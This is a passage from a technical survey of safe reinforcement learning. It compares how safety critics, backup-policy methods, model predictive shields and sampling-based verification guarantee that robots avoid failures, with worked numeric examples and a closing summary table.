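| DDPG without safety measures | 9.50 | 90% | 10.30 | 100% |
| Plain critic | 5.96 | 50% | 4.04 | 0% |
| Conservative critic | 5.57 | 70% | 6.49 | 80% |
| USC | 6.02 | 100% | 6.32 | 100% |

The headline reduction of about 40% in violations comes from CarButton1. The 2026 conference version by Bethell and colleagues states that this figure compares USC with the agent that has no safety measures. Both older critics had slightly lower costs than USC on that task. USC had a lower average cost than the conservative critic on five of the six tasks, and than the plain critic on three. Its clearer advantage is that it completed the tasks while keeping the cost near that of the older critics.

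On CarButton2, the agent with the plain critic had the lowest cost of the four. In the test runs it incurred no cost, but it also never pressed the button. Its low cost is not evidence that the critic is accurate, because an agent that hardly attempts the task can avoid every hazard even if its critic cannot tell a hazard from open ground.

In *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*, a reachability critic and safety policy led to far fewer violations on two navigation tasks than constrained policy optimization and two other baselines. The paper attributes the remaining violations to errors of the neural network. That is plausible, but the paper reports no measured critic errors for those tasks, and the safety policy could also have caused violations because it was still learning.

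Shithil and Liu avoided this problem by comparing an SQRL-style critic's warnings with the known outcomes of trajectories. But they scored each trajectory as a whole, so a warning counted as correct whether it came just before the accident or with time to spare. Even these figures therefore do not show how accurately the critic places the safety boundary.

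## Later guarantees: which still need an accurate critic

Designers rarely know how accurately a critic places the safety boundary, so a useful guarantee has to state how much error it tolerates or rest on something other than the critic. Methods published since 2021 vary widely in how far they do this. Some of their proofs still assume an exact critic, as SQRL's theorem does, though the assumption is less visible.

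### Proofs that still take exact values as given

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards*, limit how much an action may add to the current risk. Their method, ACS, accepts an action only if

A(s,a) ≤ F(α − V(s))

Here V is again the current policy's risk and A = Q − V is the advantage. The designer chooses the tolerated risk α and a concave function F with F(q) ≤ q. If the current risk is below α, the action may raise it by at most α − V. If the current risk is above α, the action must lower it. According to the theorem, this condition is sufficient for safety "both in training and after convergence".

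With the simplest choice, F(q) = q, the current risk V(s) cancels and the condition becomes Q(s,a) ≤ α, which is SQRL's filter with α as the threshold. Any other permitted F makes the test stricter, but the proof still relies on the exact values of Q(s,a) and V(s). It shows that the average risk at the next state is at most α, as long as the policy does not change. In practice, ACS evaluates the condition with two neural networks that learn alongside the policy, and the theorem has no term for their errors.

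To cover a changing policy, the proof uses the inequality from constrained policy optimization and starts by "assuming the safety certificate holds for the old policy", meaning that the new policy's actions have an average advantage of at most α under the old policy's values. The inequality divides that average by 1 − γ. With the published α = 0.2 and, for example, γ = 0.99, the assumption allows the risk to rise by as much as 20. Because the risk is a probability and can't rise by more than 1, the assumption doesn't limit it.

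ACS still did well in the 2023 experiments. When a proposed action fails the test, the method adjusts it step by step along the gradient of the learned advantage until it passes. In a simulated task where a robot arm reaches for a button next to an obstacle, this correction lowered the cost rate from 0.05 to 0.003. Two older methods, Conservative Safety Critics and Recovery RL, had rates of 0.22 and 0.44 on the same task, although Conservative Safety Critics had the lowest rate on a running task. On a real arm picking fruit, ACS averaged 0.24 collisions per episode over 50 episodes, against 1.74 for Conservative Safety Critics. This is a large improvement, but it is still far from a guarantee of safety.

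*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different weakness, which is that discounting gives distant failures little weight. Its critic predicts reward instead of a failure probability. The robot receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each safe step, higher the farther it is from danger, and a penalty of 1/(γ^t·(1 − γ)) if it enters an unsafe state at step t. The penalty grows with t exactly as fast as discounting shrinks it, so the best achievable value is positive in every state from which the robot can stay safe and negative in every state from which failure is inevitable. The filter accepts an action if its value is above zero, and otherwise executes the action with the highest value.

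Suppose a car is 20 steps from an unavoidable collision, γ is 0.7, and the car earns a reward of 0.1 per step until then. At the start of an episode, its value is about 0.33 − 3.33 = −3, while a nearby safe state has a positive value. A critic that estimates discounted failure probability would have to detect a difference of only 0.0008 between the same two states. The drawback is that the network has to fit a wide range of values. With γ = 0.99, the penalty grows from 100 at the start of an episode to about 15,000 at step 500.

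The theorem states that if the robot is in a safe state and follows the filter, the next state is safe too. It assumes the exact optimal critic and deterministic dynamics. The published proof wrongly assumes that any step out of the safe region earns a negative reward, when a step into a state from which failure is inevitable still earns a positive one. The conclusion still holds if the failure comes before the episode reaches its maximum length, because the later penalty then outweighs everything earned before it.

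Sue and colleagues acknowledge that their filter "loses guarantees in suboptimal cases", so they raise the threshold above zero. For a simulated car, they searched over settings and arrived at a threshold of 67.38. With it, the car had no violations in ten runs of 100 episodes each, but its average return was 7, compared with 46 for the unfiltered policy. The same filter kept a policy from another learning algorithm safe in 98.8% of episodes. For a soft robotic limb that had to stay within 30 degrees of vertical, they trained the critic in a simulator whose typical error was 15 degrees, and the real limb needed a threshold of 90. A designer can't derive either threshold from the theorem and has to find it by trial, and trials with too low a threshold end in violations.

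### Accuracy only in the limit

Another approach is to try to prove the critic's accuracy rather than assume it. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) proves a convergence theorem for a method called RESPO. RESPO learns the probability φ(s) that even the safest policy will violate a constraint from state s. Where φ is low, training mostly optimizes for reward while keeping the expected cost of violations at zero. Where φ is high, training mostly reduces that cost, which leads the agent back into the safe region if a way back exists.

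Under the theorem, the policy updates almost surely converge to a locally optimal policy for this combined goal. The theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and requires smooth functions and a policy that avoids violations from every starting state where that is possible. Instead of an exact critic, it requires step sizes that all shrink towards zero at suitable rates. The critics "must follow the fastest schedule", followed by the policy, the estimate of φ and finally the weight on the constraint. In the limit, the critics adjust so much faster than the policy that the policy in effect always trains on converged values.

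Training approaches that limit slowly. For example, step sizes proportional to k^−0.6 for the critics and k^−0.7 for the policy, where k counts the updates, satisfy the condition. If both start at the same size, the critics' steps are only about four times as large as the policy's after a million updates. The theorem doesn't bound the critics' errors at any point during training.

The learned estimate of φ is also discounted. With γ = 0.99, a violation certain to happen in 100 steps has an estimate of 0.37, so training would give reward a weight of 63% in that state. A locally optimal policy may still be less safe than the best one.

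In 2023, RESPO had no violations on a simulated running task and earned more reward there than the other safe methods. On several harder tasks it had some violations, though few relative to the reward it earned. When Ganai and colleagues sped up or slowed down the learning of the φ estimate by a factor of 10 or 100, the reward dropped either way, so the order of the step sizes matters in practice as well as in the proof. They list "constraining violations during training", which is the problem safe exploration has to solve, among the open problems.

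### An explicit price for critic error

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, give a bound with a separate term for the critic's error. Their method, SAILR, needs a backup policy that is safe from the starting state, though not necessarily from every other state. The critic estimates the risk of this backup policy. If an action's estimated risk exceeds that of the backup policy's choice by more than a threshold κ (η in the paper), the backup policy acts instead.

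The backup policy does not change while the agent learns, so the critic doesn't have to keep up with a moving target. This removes the circularity in SQRL's proof. SAILR's theorem holds for any policy the learner proposes, including an untrained or a reckless one. It bounds the discounted failure probability of the shielded policy, the one that the robot runs during training:

V_shielded ≤ Q̂(start) + (σ + κ)/(1 − γ)

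Q̂(start) is the critic's estimate for the backup policy in the starting state. (The theorem caps σ + κ at 2γ, which matters only when the bound is already far above 1.) The slack σ is the smallest number for which

Q̂(s,a) + σ ≥ c + γ·E[Q̂(s′,a′)]

holds for every safe state and every action, with a′ chosen by the backup policy. In other words, σ is the largest amount by which the critic's estimate falls short of the right side of its own recursion. It is a one-sided Bellman error, so the theorem does not need a separate argument from Bellman error to value error. But it is still a maximum over all states and actions, which training does not control.

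In the example of the robot on the ledge, if the careful policy is the backup, the critic is exact and γ = 0.9, climbing from the floor has an advantage of 0.081. With κ = 0, the backup policy overrides this action, so the robot stays on the floor and never falls. The same action passed SQRL's test with a threshold of 0.1. If the designer sets κ to 0.081, climbing is allowed and the bound becomes 0.81. The robot that constantly climbs up and down has a true discounted risk of 0.299, so the bound is loose but correct.

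Wagener and colleagues prove that a critic error of at most η at every state and action adds (1 + γ)·η to σ. The critic's estimate for the starting state can also be off by η. Together, these errors add 2η/(1 − γ) to the bound, on top of the backup policy's true risk. The table assumes that this risk is 0.01 and that κ is zero.

| Largest critic error η | Bound at γ = 0.9 | Bound at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
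| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 0.012 | 0.03 |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| 0.005 | 0.11 | 1.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 2.01 |

With γ = 0.99, a critic error of half a percentage point is enough to make SAILR's guarantee vacuous. The threshold κ matters almost as much, since each 0.001 adds 0.1 to the bound. SAILR's bound multiplies the error because it allows for a learner that exploits it at every step. The simpler bound of ε + η avoids this multiplication but requires a critic for the exact policy the robot runs.

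Overestimates can make σ zero, but only if they are consistent from one step to the next. Suppose the backup policy's action in some state has a true risk of 0.01, another action has a true risk of 0.10, and the critic estimates 0.10 for both. It underestimates neither risk, but the riskier action passes because the estimates are equal. The theorem accounts for this through the estimate at the previous step. For σ to be zero, an action that leads to this state must have an estimate of at least 0.099. If the critic gives it only 0.02, σ is at least 0.079. A critic that overestimates every risk, as a fully conservative critic would, can therefore still fail the condition.

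Comparing actions with the backup policy has a practical advantage over a fixed limit on risk. In a state where even the backup policy will probably fail, a filter like SQRL's rejects every action and has to use its fallback action. In SAILR, at least one action always passes, because the action with the lowest estimated risk cannot have a higher estimate than the backup policy's choice. The robot may then explore in states where the backup policy can no longer help it.

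A second theorem covers the finished policy when it runs without the backup. SAILR trains the learner on a modified task in which every intervention ends the episode with a reward of −1. The theorem adds to the bound any shortfall between the finished policy's return on that task and the best possible return. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, returns can reach 100, so keeping this addition below 0.05 requires a shortfall of less than one two-thousandth of that maximum. In their 2021 simulations, Wagener and colleagues found that SAILR had far fewer unsafe training episodes than standard constrained methods, and its finished policies also ran safely without the backup.

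### Shields that check a backup controller

Model predictive shielding (MPS) does not use a safety critic. Before each step, it simulates the learned policy's proposed action, followed by a backup controller for a fixed number of steps. The robot executes the proposed action if the simulated path avoids failure and ends in an invariant set, which is a region the robot never leaves under the backup controller. Otherwise, the backup controller acts immediately. Every accepted action therefore leaves the robot with a backup path already checked in simulation, whatever the learned policy proposes next. The designer has to verify only the backup controller, which can be very simple.

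The car from before drives at 10 m/s, travels one metre between decisions and stops within 10 metres. Its backup controller brakes fully, and standing still is its invariant set. The shield lets the car drive on for another step if the wall is at least 11 metres away. With a correct model, the car never hits the wall. But if the road is wet and the brakes achieve 4.5 m/s² instead of the 5 m/s² in the model, stopping takes 11.1 metres. A car that passes the check at 11 metres then starts braking at 10 metres and hits the wall at 3.2 m/s. The shield's guarantee therefore requires an accurate model instead of the accurate critic that SQRL required.

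Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, describe how earlier versions dealt with this. MPS and its direct extensions assume known, deterministic dynamics or use heuristics that break the guarantee. A statistical version handles random disturbances by simulating many recoveries with a known random model. If each step may fail with a probability of 0.00001, and the designer wants 99% confidence, the published formula requires about 460,000 simulated recoveries for every check. (The paper prints 46,000, which does not agree with the formula.)

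Their own shield learns the dynamics while the robot trains, using Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that attach an uncertainty to each prediction. The uncertainty is larger where data are scarce. The shield calculates a sequence of ellipsoids that should contain the robot's future states with high probability, rather than a single predicted path. It accepts the proposed action only if all the ellipsoids lie in the safe region and the last one lies in the invariant set. In the car example, suppose the predicted stopping point has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. With a tolerance of 0.00001, the shield adds a margin of 4.26 standard deviations, or 1.3 metres, and requires 12.3 metres instead of 11.

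The theorem bounds the shielded policy's failure probability by the sum of the per-step tolerances. A tolerance of 0.0001 at each of 1,000 steps gives a bound of 0.1. Unlike the bounds for SQRL, CSC and SAILR, this one involves no discounting. For an unlimited number of steps, the tolerances must shrink fast enough that their sum stays finite. With one sequence the paper suggests, keeping the total at 0.1 would require a tolerance of about 0.00000001 by step 1,000.

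The guarantee requires "privileged access to a linear backup policy" and its invariant set, and the robot must start inside that set. The Gaussian processes must also be "well calibrated", meaning the true next state stays within a known multiple of the reported uncertainty. If the model's reported standard deviation for the car on the wet road is 0.05 metres, the margin is 0.2 metres and the car can still crash. The proof also treats the predicted states as normally distributed, which is exact only in special cases. Goodall and Belardinelli found this assumption broadly true in most of their test environments.

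The theorem as stated also seems to omit a sum over the steps of the predicted recovery. The size of the ellipsoids comes from a one-dimensional normal distribution, so the tolerance is the chance of crossing one limit at one predicted step, and a strict bound would add these chances over all the steps. For 100 predicted steps and a tolerance of 0.0001, the sum for a single limit is 0.01 per check, and over 1,000 checks the bound would exceed 1. The true probability is probably much smaller, because a path that crosses a limit at one step is usually still beyond it at the next.

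At the end of training, the shielded agents had no violations in any of ten test settings, with five runs in each. MPS had none either, but it ran with known dynamics and without the disturbances and sensor noise. Early in training, the new shield allowed some violations because the Gaussian processes were not yet calibrated. CSC's guarantee also fails in this early period, although a model with few unknowns may get through it sooner than a critic that has to learn from failures.

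The guarantee can keep the learned policy from acting at all. In the most complex test, on a hopping robot with 11 observed variables, the backup controller was in charge at every step. The robot still received the full reward for not falling. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the constant use of the backup to the small size of the invariant set they could verify, and they regard finding larger sets for such robots as an open problem.

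### Testing a frozen policy

If the designer accepts a guarantee about most cases instead of all, sampling can replace a bound on the critic's largest error. Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of episodes. The chance that N independent episodes all end without failure is (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.001 and N = 3,000, this is just under 5%. After 3,000 episodes without a failure, the designer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the policy fails in at most about 0.1% of episodes. The calculation doesn't use the critic's estimates, so the guarantee holds however wrong they are.

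Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, use this reasoning to check a learned safety value. A neural network approximates a safety function like the one Fisac and colleagues computed, so some states with a positive estimate are in fact unsafe. The designer picks a margin, draws random states whose estimate is above it, and simulates the safety controller from each one. If k of the N simulations fail, the unsafe fraction is at most p with confidence 1 − β, where p is chosen so that

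Σ (N choose i)·p^i·(1 − p)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed from i = 0 to k

With k = 0, this reduces to (1 − p)^N ≤ β. In the example with 3,000 episodes, one failure raises the bound from 0.10% to 0.16%, and ten failures raise it to 0.57%.

Scenario optimization, which solves a problem under randomly sampled constraints, and conformal prediction, which sets error margins from a held-out sample, both lead to this formula. Lin and Bansal prove that conformal prediction is a special case of scenario optimization. An earlier version of their check allowed no failures, so a few badly misjudged states could force a very large margin. In a simulated problem with three cars that must avoid each other, tolerating some failures increased the certified region from 56% to 81% of the state space. The guaranteed safe share of that region fell only from 99.999% to 99.974%.

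The method needs many simulations, 3.7 million in one of these tests, and it cannot make up for a poor value function. For a rocket that had to land without entering forbidden zones, no margin gave a region that was 99.99% safe. Retraining the network on the simulated outcomes, with more weight on overoptimistic errors, made it possible to certify 19% of the state space.

### Why the test does not cover a policy that is still learning

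The 3,000 episodes are evidence only about the policy that produced them, and even a small update to that policy can matter over a long episode. Suppose an update moves at most a share D of the action probability in every state. Over 500 steps, the chance that the new policy ever acts differently from the old one is at most about 500·D. To conclude from the old test that the new policy fails in at most 1% of episodes, we would need D to be below 0.002%. CSC's updates can move about 7% of the action probability on average, so the old test does not show that the new policy meets this limit, although it may be as safe as the old one or safer.

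Testing again after every update would be valid but slow. With 1,000 updates, there are 1,000 chances for a lucky result, so each test needs a higher confidence level. To keep the overall confidence at 95% and the bound at 0.1%, every policy would need about 9,900 episodes without a failure, for a total of almost ten million episodes, or 19 years at one minute each. On a real robot, these tests would also expose it to the failures they are supposed to rule out. Testing in a simulator avoids that, but the bound then applies only to the simulator. If the real floor has more friction, as in one of SQRL's tests, the real failure rate could be higher.

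A designer might instead freeze and test only the safety controller, and let the task policy keep learning. This fails because the test draws states at random from the certified region, while the learner's actions determine where the controller has to take over, usually at the region's edge. Suppose 0.1% of the region is unsafe, and all of it lies in the outermost 1%. One in ten states there is then unsafe, so up to 10% of takeovers could end in failure, even though the certificate is correct. The failure rate would be higher if the learner found reward near the unsafe states.

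The bound applies to each episode separately, even for a frozen policy in an unchanged environment. A policy that fails in 0.1% of episodes has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 episodes.

The table lists each guarantee with the assumption that takes the place of the exact critic.

| Method | What the proof gives | For which policy | During or after training | In place of an exact critic |
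|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS | Average risk at the next state is at most α | A policy that does not change; the extension to updates assumes the old policy is already safe | Claimed for both | Nothing: the proof uses exact values |
| Q-learning safety filter | The next state is safe | Any task policy behind the filter, with deterministic dynamics | Only once the critic is exact | Nothing: in practice, a threshold found by trial |
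| RESPO | Convergence to a locally optimal policy | The policy that training approaches | After training, in the limit | Critics that converge faster than the policy |
| SAILR with backup | Discounted risk is at most Q̂(start) + (σ + κ)/(1 − γ) | Any learner, combined with a fixed backup policy | During | A bound σ on the largest one-sided Bellman error |
| SAILR without backup | The same bound plus the policy's shortfall in return | A nearly optimal policy for the modified task | After | The same bound σ |
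| Model predictive shielding | A safe recovery is always available | Any learner, combined with a backup controller | Both | An exact model and an invariant set |
| Gaussian-process shield | Failure probability is at most the sum of the per-step tolerances | Any learner, combined with a backup controller | Both, once the model is calibrated | A calibrated model and an invariant set |
| Scenario or conformal check | At most a fraction p of sampled starting states is unsafe, with confidence 1 − β | One frozen policy | After | Independent test episodes in the same environment |
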